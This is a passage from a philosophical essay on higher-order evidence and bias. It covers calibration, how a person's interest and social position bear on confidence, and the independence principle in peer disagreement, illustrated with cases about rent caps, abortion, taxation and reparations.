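Suppose a landlord has the same wish but managed hundreds of flats under an earlier cap. He believes such claims 95 percent of the time when they are true and 38 percent of the time when they are false. His credence in *p* should be about 0.71, slightly above the neutral judge's. So a man with a stake in a question should not always be less sure of his answer than someone without one, because the stake may come with relevant experience.

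The model gives a less obvious result when a landlord *rejects* the claim he would like to believe. The first landlord rejects 10 percent of the true claims and 40 percent of the false ones. If he concludes that the cap will not take flats off the market, his credence in that conclusion should be

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80.

| Judge | Believes *p* when true | Believes *p* when false | Credence in *p* if he believes it | Credence in not-*p* if he rejects *p* |
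|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Interested | 90% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Interested, better informed | 95% | 38% | 0.71 | 0.93 |

We can be more confident in a belief that goes against the believer's interests, because it usually takes strong evidence to overcome the wish to believe otherwise. Courts use a similar idea when they admit hearsay that was damaging to the person who said it. But the extra confidence is justified only if we are right about what the person wanted to believe.

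The first landlord is right in 65 percent of all cases. If he set his credence in every conclusion at 0.65, he would be too confident when he believed *p* and not confident enough when he rejected it. Any version of the calibration idea that handles bias must therefore consider which conclusion a person reached.

### Starting odds

These results also depend on *p* being as likely as not at the start. Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, objects that calibrationism relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is. Suppose one firm in ten pays women less than men for the same work. A woman concludes that her firm does, and people in her position judge such cases correctly 80 percent of the time, whether or not the firm underpays. Among a hundred firms, they would correctly identify eight of the ten that underpay women and wrongly accuse eighteen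 of the other ninety. Only 8 of their 26 accusations would be correct, so her credence should be about 0.31, rather than the 0.80 given by the simple rule.

The repair is to use Bayes' rule, as the landlord examples did. If *b* is the credence a person started with and *r* is her reliability, the credence she should have after concluding that a claim is true is

*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)).

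Schoenfield (2025) points out in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* that when an instrument does no better than chance, so that *r* is 0.5, the formula gives back *b*. So a person who was 0.8 confident of something, reasoned about new evidence, and then learned that her reasoning was no better than chance should return to 0.8 and has no reason to go to 0.5.

This is harder to apply to class or gender than to a drug. Anton can go back to what he thought before the drug. But a man who learns that his wealthy upbringing has distorted his views on taxation may find that it also shaped what seemed likely to him before he had read anything about tax. He then has no earlier credence he can safely return to, and has to look for a starting point outside his own opinions, such as what happened in countries that tried the policy.

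### Objections to matching confidence to reliability

The Calibration Rule can easily be adjusted to include base rates. A more fundamental objection is that, under the rule, rational confidence doesn't depend on what the evidence supports. Sliwa and Horowitz imagine that Anton's colleague Anna studies the same medical evidence in the next room and irrationally concludes that dose A is right. She hears the same story about mushrooms. Under the rule, Anna is just as rational with a credence of 0.6 in A as Anton is with a credence of 0.6 in B, even though only she misread the evidence.

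Under their own principle, *Evidential Calibration*, a person's credence in the claim that her evidence really favours should equal the expected reliability of her educated guess. Anton and Anna should both be 0.6 confident of B, so Anna has gone wrong. Similarly, the rich man can't make a badly supported belief about his tax cut rational just by admitting that he may be biased and holding it less firmly. He should switch sides if the figures favour the other one.

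Christensen thinks defenders of calibration can accept this without changing the rule. Someone who blunders and then responds properly to evidence of her unreliability still ends up with a less rational belief than someone who got every step right. This reply has some merit, because Anna cannot simply follow Evidential Calibration. She would have to know which dose the evidence favours, and she is wrong about that.

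Under Evidential Calibration, rational confidence depends on which way the evidence points but not on how strongly. If Anton expects to be right 60 percent of the time, his credence in B should be 0.6 whether the medical evidence supports B to degree 0.7 or 0.99. Sliwa and Horowitz defend this with an example from mathematics. A valid proof supports its conclusion as strongly as anything could, yet a mathematician who learns that she has been drugged should still doubt her result. They concede that the principle gives first-order evidence a rather small role, and leave open whether there is a better compromise.

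Calibration also seems to reduce accuracy. If Aisha, the pilot at high altitude, believed what her gauges support, she would almost certainly have a credence of 0.99 in a truth, whereas calibration leaves her at 0.5. Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, agrees that ignoring the altitude is the better policy for anyone who succeeds in *conforming* to it. But people sometimes fail to carry out their plans. A holiday on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip, but it would be foolish to plan one. If Aisha *plans* to believe what the gauges support, she should expect to misread them half the time and end up 0.99 confident of something false.

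The same comparison works for a member of group B, who is right about the housing office 60 percent of the time. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, is the square of the distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If she is always 0.9 confident of her prediction, her average score will be

0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33.

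If she is always 0.6 confident, it will be

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

Lower is better, so she does better by calibrating. Schoenfield shows that calibration also wins in Aisha's case on every measure of accuracy that is "strictly proper", meaning roughly that nobody can expect a better score by adopting a credence other than her own. Horowitz objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if we judge plans by their results, the best plan might be to have a sandwich before thinking about the question, which may be good advice but is not a principle of rational belief.

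Sliwa and Horowitz give another argument for calibration, based on what would happen if Anton refused to lower his confidence. Suppose he works out doses for a long list of patients and is highly confident of each, while also believing that the mushrooms make him right only 60 percent of the time. He could look down the list, count nearly every dose as correct, and conclude that the mushrooms never affected him, all without checking on a single patient. In the same way, a white juror who trusted all his own judgements of police testimony could conclude, without any independent check, that he was free of the bias that researchers had found in other white jurors.

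### When learning of an advantage can raise confidence

These principles apply to good news about a person's judgement as well as bad. Roush states that someone who learns that she has been underconfident should raise her credence. But there is a limit to how much good news should raise it. Sliwa and Horowitz give the example of weather data of a kind that precedes rain 75 percent of the time. Someone who is certain that she has read the data correctly should be 0.75 confident of rain, and no further evidence of her skill at reading weather data should raise her confidence above that.

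Suppose a cleaner has noticed which offices are emptying and which managers have stopped coming in, and concludes that her employer is about to cut jobs. Such evidence, read correctly, points to the truth 90 percent of the time. She knows that people misread such things, and expects to read them correctly seven times out of eight. She will be right if she correctly reads evidence that points to the truth, or if she misreads evidence that points away from it. Her expected reliability is therefore

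0.90 × 0.875 + 0.10 × 0.125 = 0.80.

Then she learns that people who have cleaned offices for years almost never misread these signs. She can now raise her credence from 0.80 to about 0.90, because she no longer needs the discount she made for her own fallibility. If she had never made that discount and was already at 0.90, she should stay there.

This is the double counting objection to raising one's confidence on learning of an advantage. It also applied to Elsabeth once she had taken her waits at the doors into account.

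It is easy to count evidence twice because the same experience often bears both on a question and on how well someone can judge it. In *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, Hedden and Dorst (2021) argue that a person's evidence does not divide into a first-order part and a higher-order part, because on standard assumptions almost any piece of evidence is partly evidence about what it is rational to think. When colleagues repeatedly talk over a woman in meetings, each interruption is evidence about how they treat women, and it also suggests that she is well placed to judge this. If she works out what the interruptions show and then raises her confidence again because she experienced them, she counts the same evidence twice and ends up overconfident.

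How far a person's confidence can rise therefore depends on how much she has already discounted her own judgment. Sliwa and Horowitz acknowledge that their principle treats someone with no evidence about her own reliability the same as someone with abundant evidence that she is perfectly reliable. They accept this odd result because, like Vavova, they think the alternative leads to scepticism. It follows that a woman who has never doubted her reading of her colleagues gains no confidence from learning that women tend to read such situations well, while a woman whose family has told her for years that she imagines things may gain a good deal.

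People can also double-count doubts. Sliwa and Horowitz draw on Vavova's observation that we should already expect to make mistakes with messy evidence, so a reminder that we are fallible is partly "old news". The landlord who has lowered his confidence from 0.70 to 0.60 because of his stake in the rent cap doesn't need to lower it again whenever a tenant mentions that stake.

### Overconfidence by gender and class

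Few studies report how often members of a social group are right about a particular political question. Researchers have more often measured whether groups differ in overconfidence, and a person might use her group's average overconfidence to correct her own credences.

Barber and Odean (2001), in *Boys Will Be Boys*, examined the accounts of more than 35,000 American households at a discount brokerage. They reasoned that overconfident investors trade too much, and used gender as a stand-in for overconfidence because earlier research had suggested that men were more overconfident than women about finance. Men traded 45 percent more than women. Trading lowered men's net returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72. This fits with the men being more overconfident, but the brokerage records do not measure confidence, and some of the men may have traded more just because they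 enjoyed it.

The experimental evidence for a gender gap in confidence is weaker than many people suppose. *Men Are from Mars, and Women Too* (Bandiera, Parekh, Petrongolo and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of two decades of economic experiments. These indicated that men and women are both typically overconfident, and the combined results could not rule out that they are equally so. Findings also varied so much between experiments that one result was little help in predicting the next. Experts surveyed for the paper, however, tended to believe that men are overconfident and women underconfident. A woman who raises her credences because she has heard that women lack confidence may therefore be making them less accurate.

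On class, Belmi, Neale, Reiff and colleagues (2020), in *The Social Advantage of Miscalibrated Individuals*, studied more than 150,000 small-business owners in Mexico applying for loans. The applicants took a short cognitive test and estimated how well they had done compared with others. Those of higher social class tended to overrate their standing more. In a further study, American students from higher-class backgrounds were more likely to overrate their performance on a trivia quiz, and strangers who watched them in mock job interviews mistook their overconfidence for competence.

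These results bear on calibration less directly than they seem to. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, distinguish overestimating your performance, overrating yourself relative to others, and being too certain that your answers are right. Roush's rule corrects only the last of these, which is a mismatch between credence and accuracy. The Mexican study measured how people ranked themselves against others. A rich student who reads it has a reason to doubt that she beat her classmates at trivia, but much less reason to doubt any particular answer she gave.

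Even a real difference in overconfidence between groups might have little effect on how confident their members should be. Suppose that when people say they are 90 percent sure of something, they are right 78 percent of the time, with men right 76 percent of the time and women 80 percent. A man who is 90 percent sure and knows only the overall figure should lower his confidence to 78 percent. If he then learns the figure for men, he should lower it to 76 percent. The overconfidence of people in general accounts for 12 of the 14 points of his correction.

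If he has kept a record of his own predictions, it is a better guide than either average. Suppose it contains two hundred predictions about which he felt 90 percent sure, and 176 of them came true. His credence in predictions of the same kind should then be close to 0.88, and the fact that he is a man should hardly change it.

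## When one position gives reasons both for doubt and for trust

Nobody can keep such a record for moral opinions, because no later event shows which were right. When Abby's conservative friend Conor asks whether she thinks abortion is permissible just because she is a woman, she has to judge how being a woman has affected her thinking. She is of reproductive age and lives in Texas, where access to abortion is under threat, so she stands to gain if abortion is legal. She has also thought hard about what an unwanted pregnancy does to a woman's body and life, how a fetus develops, and what goes into a decision a woman makes with her doctor.

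Brinkerhoff calls this a case of *double higher-order evidence*. Abby's gender is evidence of error because it gives her an interest in one answer, and evidence of accuracy because it has helped her notice things that others overlook. She has to weigh the two separately for each belief.

Brinkerhoff therefore defines an irrelevant influence more narrowly than Vavova does. It must have no bearing on whether the belief is true, and also none on how well placed the person is to judge. By this definition, Conor cannot call Abby's gender an irrelevant influence until he shows that it did not improve her evidence or her grasp of it.

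Brinkerhoff illustrates how a social position can improve someone's evidence with Benoît, a chef who runs a restaurant and is eating at another one. He notices that the tables are about five feet apart, that the server has too much to do and that the food takes half an hour. His companion could have noticed all this, but she has no interest in restaurants. Benoît can also taste rosemary and thyme in the soup. She could not, because she does not know one herb from another.

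Brinkerhoff assumes that a social position can help with moral questions in the same way. The comparison is only partly convincing. Benoît can ask the cook what is in the soup, but Abby has nobody who can confirm her moral judgment. A person can also notice a consideration without giving it the right weight. Abby may understand the burdens of pregnancy better than Conor does and still misjudge how they compare with whatever moral claims a fetus has.

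The evidence of error is stronger the more a person wants the claim to be true, the more likely this desire is to have affected how she handled the evidence, and the further it would have pushed her. The evidence of accuracy depends on the size of her advantage and on whether people in the contrasting group (men, in Abby's case) have a different advantage of their own. Abby can use these considerations herself, but Brinkerhoff does not think they entitle Conor to treat her as a spokeswoman, and cites the philosopher Emmalon Davis on the harm of expecting someone to represent her whole group.

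### Wanting the truth, and wanting things to change

In Career Deliberation, a Black employee called Ben is deciding whether to leave his company or wait for a promotion. He wants to know whether the company promotes Black and white staff at different rates. A mistake in either direction could harm him, so he has an interest in believing the truth, whatever it is. Brinkerhoff concludes that Ben's evidence of error is trivial and easily outweighed by his evidence of accuracy, since he is especially likely to notice disparities that hurt people like him.

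But someone who wants the truth can have other desires too. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* models people who want to be accurate but also want to reach particular conclusions, and applies the model to beliefs about discrimination. If the company passed Ben over last year, he might prefer to explain this by discrimination rather than weak performance, because he wants to think well of his work. Or he might dread looking for another job, and so prefer to think that the company treats everyone fairly. His interest in the truth gives him a reason to resist both temptations, but it does not guarantee that he will.

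Fatima, in Departmental Climate, does stand to gain from one answer. She is a professor in a philosophy department where men vastly outnumber women. Nobody has complained of sexual harassment, but she has noticed that some professors close the door when they meet male graduate students and leave it open for female ones. They go out for beer only with the men, and talk openly about needing to invite "at least one woman" to speak. They also seem to expect women to do most of the department's emotional labour, such as comforting upset students. When investigators ask Fatima to rate the department's friendliness to women from 1 to 10, she gives it a 4. The department has promised to improve if the investigators find a problem, so a low rating could benefit her.

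Brinkerhoff thinks this interest gives Fatima little reason to doubt her belief that the department is unfriendly to women, because she wants the improvements as a result of that belief. To check which came first, Brinkerhoff asks whether the person would still have the desire if the belief were false. If the department were already friendly to women, Fatima would not need the improvements and would probably not want them. Her desire is therefore unlikely to have produced her belief, and she may keep the belief. The same goes for Elsabeth if she knows that a bad result in the accessibility survey will get her the push buttons.

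But what Fatima wants depends on what she thinks of the department, not on what it is like. If it were friendly and she had misread it, she would want the improvements just as much. To say that she would not want them in a friendly department, we have to assume that she would recognise it as friendly, which is what is in doubt. A better test is whether she would still want the improvements if she *came to believe* that the department was friendly. If not, her desire does depend on what she believes about the department.

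Even then, the desire may help sustain the belief. After a year of campaigning for the improvements, Fatima might be slow to notice that her colleagues had changed.

A person can also pass the test with one desire and fail it with another. Worsnip distinguishes wanting something to be true from wanting to *believe* it. Fatima might want to believe that her colleagues are sexist because this would explain why they ignored her last paper. She might still want to believe this if the department is friendly, since her colleagues might then have ignored the paper because it was bad. Brinkerhoff calls the test good but not infallible, and a careful person would apply it to every motive she can think of, including the unflattering ones.

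The verdict on Fatima is still plausible, mainly because of the details. Other people can check who closes the door and who gets invited for beer, but it is much harder for them to check whether all this adds up to a 4 or a 6. Her motives are also more likely to have affected that part of her judgement.

### A tax cut for the very rich

In Tax Break, Veronica is a venture capitalist worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The government is considering a tax cut that would let very rich people keep millions more, in the hope that they will invest it in local businesses. She has often seen investments by her and her rich peers save young companies and create well-paid jobs. She believes the tax cut would benefit everyone.

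Veronica's desire fails the test because she would want the tax cut even if it benefited only the rich. Her experience is some evidence of accuracy, but Brinkerhoff rates it "middling" because working-class people are better placed to see what welfare programmes do for people and how earlier tax cuts for the rich failed to help anyone else. The evidence of error is stronger, so she should revise her belief.

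What other people know counts against Veronica because she claims that the tax cut would benefit *everyone*, and she sees mostly one side of its effects through her work. She meets founders who received money and seldom meets people who lost a public service. She did save companies, and if she believed only that investors can rescue a struggling company, the experience of a nurse who has seen a clinic close would give her much less reason to revise.

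Flores (2025), in *Identity-protective reasoning*, defends some of the motivated reasoning that counts against Veronica. When people reason in ways that protect a social identity, different groups keep testing different beliefs, which insures a society against its total evidence being misleading. Society might therefore benefit from having some rich people who stubbornly defend low taxes. But the benefit comes from having people on several sides who stubbornly defend their views, and some of them must be wrong, so it gives Veronica no reason to think that she is right.

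### Two beliefs about abortion

Like Veronica, Abby would still have her interest if her belief were false, since access to legal abortion would benefit her even if abortion were wrong. But Brinkerhoff concludes that Abby may go on believing that abortion is generally permissible and should be legal. Abby has less to gain than Veronica, because she does not know whether she will ever need an abortion, or how hard it would be to get one if Texas banned it. Brinkerhoff also considers Abby's evidence of accuracy fairly strong, and doubts that being a man helps anyone notice a different set of moral considerations.

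In a variant, Abby believes that the Fourteenth Amendment's right to privacy includes a right to abortion, and that the Supreme Court was therefore wrong to overturn *Roe v. Wade* in *Dobbs v. Jackson*. She has about as much to gain if this belief is true as she did with the first. But being a woman gives her no obvious advantage in interpreting the Constitution. The evidence of error is now stronger than the evidence of reliability, and she may have to revise her belief. A person can thus have good reason to keep one belief and doubt another on the same topic, even when she has about as much to gain from either being true.

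This is the most useful result in the paper, and it can be taken further than Brinkerhoff takes it. Abby infers from "abortion is permissible" that abortion should be legal. Brinkerhoff allows this step by assuming that the case for a ban rests on abortion being wrong. But what a state may forbid is a separate question, and Abby's experience may help her less with it. Some legal questions, though, do depend on what women's lives are like. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring married women to notify their husbands before an abortion, largely because of evidence about wives whose husbands abused them.

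The test of whether a desire depends on a belief has a particular problem with moral claims. Many philosophers think that if abortion is permissible, it could not have been wrong unless some other fact about it had been different. Then "if abortion were wrong, and all else the same" describes something impossible. On the standard theory of such conditionals, anything follows from an impossible supposition, so it is true both that Abby would still want legal abortion and that she would not. The revised test avoids this problem by asking what Abby would want if she came to *believe* that abortion is wrong, which is possible. She may not know the answer, though, and a friend who has seen her change her mind on other subjects might guess better.

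### Where the weights come from

Philosophers do not seem to have published replies to the paper yet, but an obvious objection is that its weights are Brinkerhoff's own impressions. Brinkerhoff judges Abby's evidence of accuracy strong enough "by my lights", and does not specify how much advantage it takes to offset a given interest.

This matters because interest and experience often grow together. If Abby becomes pregnant and does not want to be, she has far more to gain from legal abortion, and she also knows at first hand what she could previously only imagine. Both kinds of evidence grow stronger, and she cannot tell from Brinkerhoff's list of factors which has grown more. The same is true of a tenant facing eviction or a man the police keep stopping.

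The comparison with men is also too narrow. Brinkerhoff looks for a rival advantage only within the same category, comparing women's experience with men's and rich people's with poor people's. But the people who notice what Abby misses might differ from her in some way other than gender. Some disabled people, for example, object to abortions that parents choose because of a disability, and they may see something about the practice that she does not. If working-class experience can reduce the weight of Veronica's experience, I don't see why disabled people's experience should not reduce the weight of Abby's.

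Opinion surveys are a rough check on the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that 64 percent of women and 60 percent of men think abortion should generally be legal, and that everyone else thinks it should not. The two groups then differ in accuracy by four points whichever side is right, with women ahead if the majority is right and men ahead if it is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two groups can never differ more in accuracy than they do in opinion, and some American surveys have found a gap between men and women on abortion about as small as this one.

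So the mere fact that Abby is a woman is weak evidence both of error and of accuracy on this question. Brinkerhoff could reply that women's advantage lies in understanding the reasons on each side, and that a woman who opposes abortion may also understand those reasons better than most men do. That may be so, but it is an advantage on a different question. Abby can still keep her belief, as Brinkerhoff says, but more because her gender is such weak evidence either way than because it gives her a strong reason for trust. She has better evidence in what she has noticed and thought about.

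### When the two kinds of evidence balance

In the Reparations case, an African American student called Jaren has researched slavery reparations extensively. He believes that the government should make substantial cash payments to African Americans who, like him, descend from enslaved people. Jake, a white friend, wonders aloud whether Jaren believes this because he is Black. Jaren has a reason to doubt his judgment, since he and his community stand to gain a lot of money. He also has a reason to trust it, because he has seen how the legacy of slavery still harms African American communities. Brinkerhoff finds the case hard and says that the details could decide it either way, but that Jaren might reasonably judge the two kinds of evidence to be about equally strong.

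In that case he may keep his belief under Vavova's principle, because evenly balanced evidence gives him no good reason to think he is mistaken. The stricter rule, which Vavova and Christensen both reject, would require him to revise it, because the evidence also gives him no reason to think he is not mistaken.

A small calculation supports leaving the belief alone. Suppose people who study such questions as carefully as Jaren has are right 75 percent of the time. Being Black may have raised his own reliability to 90 percent or lowered it to 60, and he thinks these equally likely. His expected reliability is then still 75 percent, so if his credence was already about 0.75, he has no reason to change it. But he has more to learn than someone whose race certainly made no difference, because finding out which way his race had affected him would move his credence by 15 points.

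This would explain why Brinkerhoff recommends extra caution in such cases and suggests, but does not require, that Jaren do "further homework". He might look for more evidence, or talk to other Black students who have thought carefully about reparations. But most of those students would also stand to gain, so they would be a poor check on his motives. He could learn more from a Black student whose parents came from Nigeria. She may know from her own life how America treats Black people, but she would receive nothing under his proposal, so if she agreed with him, it would not be because of the money.

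The verdict is harder to defend once we consider Jake's opinion. Vavova's principle implies that Cohen should be less sure of the analytic/synthetic distinction because he thought Oxford and Harvard equally good places to study it. Suppose that most Black students who have studied reparations agree with Jaren, that most white students who have studied them agree with Jake, and that Jaren considers the two groups equally well placed to judge. Jaren is then in Cohen's position. One group is wrong, and as far as he can tell without relying on his view of reparations, it could as easily be his own. So the principle Brinkerhoff uses to argue that Jaren may keep his belief seems to require him to be less confident in it.

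Brinkerhoff can reply that a footnote sets aside all higher-order evidence from other sources, and disagreement is one such source. This makes the verdict consistent but limits its use, because people who are told "you just believe that because you are Black" usually hear it from someone who disagrees with them.

### Whether confidence can also rise

In the main text, evidence of accuracy can only protect a belief. Brinkerhoff adds in a footnote that, in terms of credences, it may be rational for a believer to become *more* confident when the overall effect of her social identity is positive. The footnote contains no argument for this claim, which does not follow directly from a principle about what to do when you have reason to think you are mistaken.

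Vavova's principle can supply part of an argument for raising confidence, since it covers overconfidence, and underconfidence seems to be a mistake of the same kind. But learning that you are well placed to judge a question does not by itself give you reason to think you have been underconfident about it. Worsnip warns that evidence that your beliefs are rational raises somewhat different issues from evidence that they are irrational, so we cannot simply reverse the argument for lowering confidence.

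The calibration approach gives clearer support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out that news about a person's reliability can leave her steadfast, more cautious or "emboldened". Fatima could reasonably be emboldened if she had first thought of rating her department a 3 but raised it to a 4 only because a colleague once called her oversensitive. If she then learned that women in such departments usually judge them accurately, she would have good reason to go back to 3.

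## Whether anyone can judge who sees clearly without assuming the answer

Before Fatima can learn that women in such departments usually judge them accurately, somebody has to compare the women's ratings with how friendly the departments really are, which is exactly what people disagree about. The same difficulty arises for racism and taxation. Suppose the employees of a large company review 100 promotion decisions. The Black employees think race affected about 50 of them, and the white employees think it affected about 10. If the true figure is 45, the Black employees judged better, and if it is 15, the white employees did. If each treats their own estimate as the true figure, a white manager who estimated 10 will conclude that his Black colleagues are oversensitive, and a Black colleague who estimated 50 will conclude that white people fail to notice racism.

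### The independence requirement

Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* formulates the Independence principle for disagreements. When you assess how far to trust another person's opinion about a claim, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion. Otherwise you could argue that the claim is true, that anyone who denies it must therefore be wrong, and that you can ignore them. A non-expert could use this argument to dismiss every expert in a field.

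Setting aside only the conclusion would not be enough. In the restaurant example, the diner who got $43 might remember that his figure was $42.87 before rounding. He could then argue that his friend's $45 must be wrong without mentioning $43. But the $42.87 came from the same calculation that his friend's answer has called into question.

Independence also rules out Dworkin's reply that a person can consider her upbringing lucky, if her only reason for thinking so is that it led her to the right answer.

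Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes what would happen if people could judge this way. You and a friend independently judge a long series of horse races without learning the results, and you start out thinking that you are equally good at it. Suppose that whenever you disagree, you are entitled to be 70 percent confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you should expect to have been right in about 70 of them. You would then have strong evidence that you are the better judge, just from comparing two lists of opinions. Elga thinks this would be absurd even if you really were the better judge. The white manager makes the same mistake with promotions.

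You may still consider the circumstances of a disagreement. If your friend says each share of a modest dinner is $280, you can reasonably think she made the mistake, because you would have predicted beforehand that an answer you found insane would probably be wrong. But if she finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has been right half the time in past disputes of this kind, your reaction gives you no advantage. Arguments about racism are often like this, with each side finding the other's view incredible.

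### Whether independence discards too much

Independence seems to be the source of Kelly's complaint that the equal weight view ignores the original evidence. In one of his cases, two peers have credences of 0.7 and 0.9 in a claim that their evidence supports only to degree 0.2. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.8. Kelly finds it implausible that this would make their confidence rational. Christensen agrees that it would not, but replies that conciliation is the right response to only one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion, and cannot correct everything else they got wrong. Two landlords who average their opinions of a rent cap have still made a mistake if neither read the figures properly.

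Christensen also argues that anyone who gives weight to disagreement must set some reasoning aside. Suppose a diner is splitting a $71.20 bill with one other person and adding a 20 percent tip. He calculates that each share is $42.72, which rounds up to $43. This follows with certainty, so if he relied fully on his calculation, he would stay just as sure even if a roomful of mathematicians said $45. Nearly everyone thinks that disagreement from one equally reliable friend should make him less sure, so he must at least partly set the calculation aside while he considers whether he has made a mistake.

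Jennifer Lackey and Ernest Sosa have raised a harder kind of case. A diner works out the shares on paper, checks them several times with a calculator and gets $43 every time. His friend says $45 and insists she was just as careful. It seems reasonable for him to suspect that something is wrong with *her*, and his only reason appears to be that she denies something he has carefully worked out. Christensen replies that the diner has another reason. Two people who have both checked so carefully almost never get different answers, so one of them is probably joking, lying or not really paying attention. The diner can rule these things out more easily for himself than for his friend. He could have reasoned this way before he saw the bill, so the reasoning doesn't depend on his answer.

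This distinction is useful in disputes about discrimination. Suppose a woman concludes from what her manager said at a meeting that her firm discriminates against mothers. A colleague disagrees. She cannot discount his opinion on the grounds that the firm discriminates, but she can point out that she was at the meeting and he was not.

It is still unclear exactly how much a person should set aside. If nearly all her beliefs support one another to some degree, setting aside all the support for one would leave her unable to judge anyone. Christensen tentatively suggests setting aside only the disputed steps. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to Christensen's requirement and proposes a version that lets a person keep her view in more cases.

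### Ann and Beth

Christensen's suggestion works well for restaurant bills, where the friends agree about almost everything except the total. Elga describes two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They also disagree about whether human beings have souls, whether it is permissible to withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics.

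Elga argues that Ann does not regard Beth as a peer on abortion. Even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth has been wrong about most related questions and so is likely to be wrong about this one. The equal weight view therefore does not require Ann to give Beth's opinion as much weight as her own.

Elga considers the objection that Ann is not entitled to assume she is right about the related questions, since Beth disputes those too, and that she should instead treat the whole cluster as one large disagreement. He replies that once Ann sets aside so much of her outlook, there is no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. You can say what you would think of Jennifer Lopez if you ignored the tabloids, but not what you would think of her if you ignored your belief that the Earth exists. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics and film criticism, but she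 would rely partly on her own ethical views to decide whether those abilities make someone better at ethics. So neither has neutral ground for counting the other as a peer.

This helps explain why the equal weight view does not require people to suspend judgement on every controversial subject. It also has the odd result that Ann should usually give more weight to dissent from a political ally than from an opponent. Elga accepts this, but adds that Ann should still listen to her opponents' arguments with an open mind. Even if the mere fact that Beth disagrees does not move her, she may still find that Beth has a good argument.

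Christensen doubts that Ann would be left with no opinion of Beth, since she still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks the pressure to revise weakens gradually as the area of disagreement widens. This seems closer to real life, where people who disagree about abortion usually agree about much else.

### Two views of one company

In *The Bias Paradox*, Engqvist (2020) imagines a company survey that asks whether skin colour affects a person's chance of becoming chief executive. Magnus, who is white, grew up rich and holds an important position in the company. He answers no, because he knows nearly everyone there and is certain that none of them would deny a person of colour a fair chance. Henry, a person of colour who grew up poor, cleans the company's floors. He answers yes, because many people of colour never get the education the job requires.

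If this is all they disagree about, Magnus has an independent reason to become less confident. He can accept that Henry knows more about poor schools, and Henry can accept that Magnus knows more about the executives. The survey is about a person's whole route to the top, and Magnus has seen only the last part of it.

But suppose Henry and Magnus also disagree about whether unequal results indicate unfairness, whether people who complain of racism usually exaggerate, and whether comfortable people can recognise it. Each can now discount the other's answer because of these related views, as Ann discounts Beth's. If they set these views aside as well, they can no longer decide whether Henry's experiences have made him more perceptive or just more suspicious. Standpoint theorists hold that marginalised people tend to see discrimination more accurately, while critics of the theory may think that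 such people see it where there is none. Neither claim can settle the dispute, because each man would accept only the one that supports his answer.

### Whether a lack of neutral ground is a reason for doubt

Under GIRP, Ann may keep her belief, because she has no good independent reason to think she is mistaken. Vavova rejects a stricter rule that she calls the *No Independent Reason Principle*, or NIRP. It requires you to revise your confidence in a claim to the extent that you lack good independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken about such matters. The two principles agree when Ann has independent evidence that she is reliable, or that she is unreliable. When she has no independent evidence either way, only GIRP lets her keep her confidence.

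NIRP has some appeal. If a judge's brother is on trial, we want positive assurance that she can be fair, not just a lack of proof that she can't. But we can ask this of her because we have plenty of other judges and a good idea of how having a brother on trial affects a judge.

White suspects that worries like Cohen's depend on a principle of this kind, and objects that it leads to general scepticism. If someone asks how you know you are not a brain in a vat, you might mention what you see or remember, but the brain would seem to see or remember the same things. You therefore have no independent reason to think you are reliable, and NIRP would require you to doubt nearly everything. White concludes that people must sometimes be entitled to endorse their own reasoning "from within". Vavova thinks this is too permissive, because it would also excuse the participant in the video experiment who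 uses her reading of the data to prove that nobody had biased her. GIRP rules out the participant's reply without requiring anyone to refute the sceptic first.

Christensen makes a similar choice about disagreement. He imagines a man in a foil hat who has seen Elvis in his morning waffle and thinks that nearly everyone else is deluded. The man disputes so much that you have almost no undisputed grounds for showing that you reason better than he does. If you had to show this to keep your beliefs, you would have to give up most of them. Christensen prefers the principle that you should move towards someone's view only to the extent that you have independent reason to think he is as well informed as you are and as likely to reason correctly. You have little independent reason to think this about the man in the hat.

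Vavova tests the two principles on a variant of Cohen's case in which all of Cohen's beliefs rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction. To assess himself independently, he would have to set aside the distinction and every other belief he has, which would leave him unable to judge anything. NIRP would require him to revise his belief in the distinction because he cannot make this assessment, but GIRP would not. Vavova thinks GIRP gives the right result, because people can only evaluate evidence against background beliefs that they take for granted.

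GIRP seems to require less of people the further a bias has spread through their beliefs, which is worrying. Suppose two boys grow up in a white supremacist sect. One learns only its opinions about race. The other also learns from it which historians to trust, which witnesses lie and what counts as intelligence. The second boy has less independent ground for suspecting the sect, so GIRP may require less of him, although the sect has misled him more. Vavova could reply that GIRP governs how people should respond to evidence of error, and does not imply that a belief was reasonable to begin with. The second boy may have ignored good evidence against the sect long before he wondered whether it had biased him. His beliefs also probably don't all rest on the sect's teaching, since he can count, read a calendar and notice when the sect's predictions fail.

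### The bias paradox

Feminist philosophers face a closely related problem, which Louise Antony named the *bias paradox* in 1993. As Antony explains in *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022), feminist critics argued that all human knowledge is partial, because people's circumstances limit what they can know, and that nobody can achieve a "view from nowhere". They also criticised male scholars for the bias in their work. But if nobody can be impartial, it is hard to say what is wrong with men's partiality in particular.

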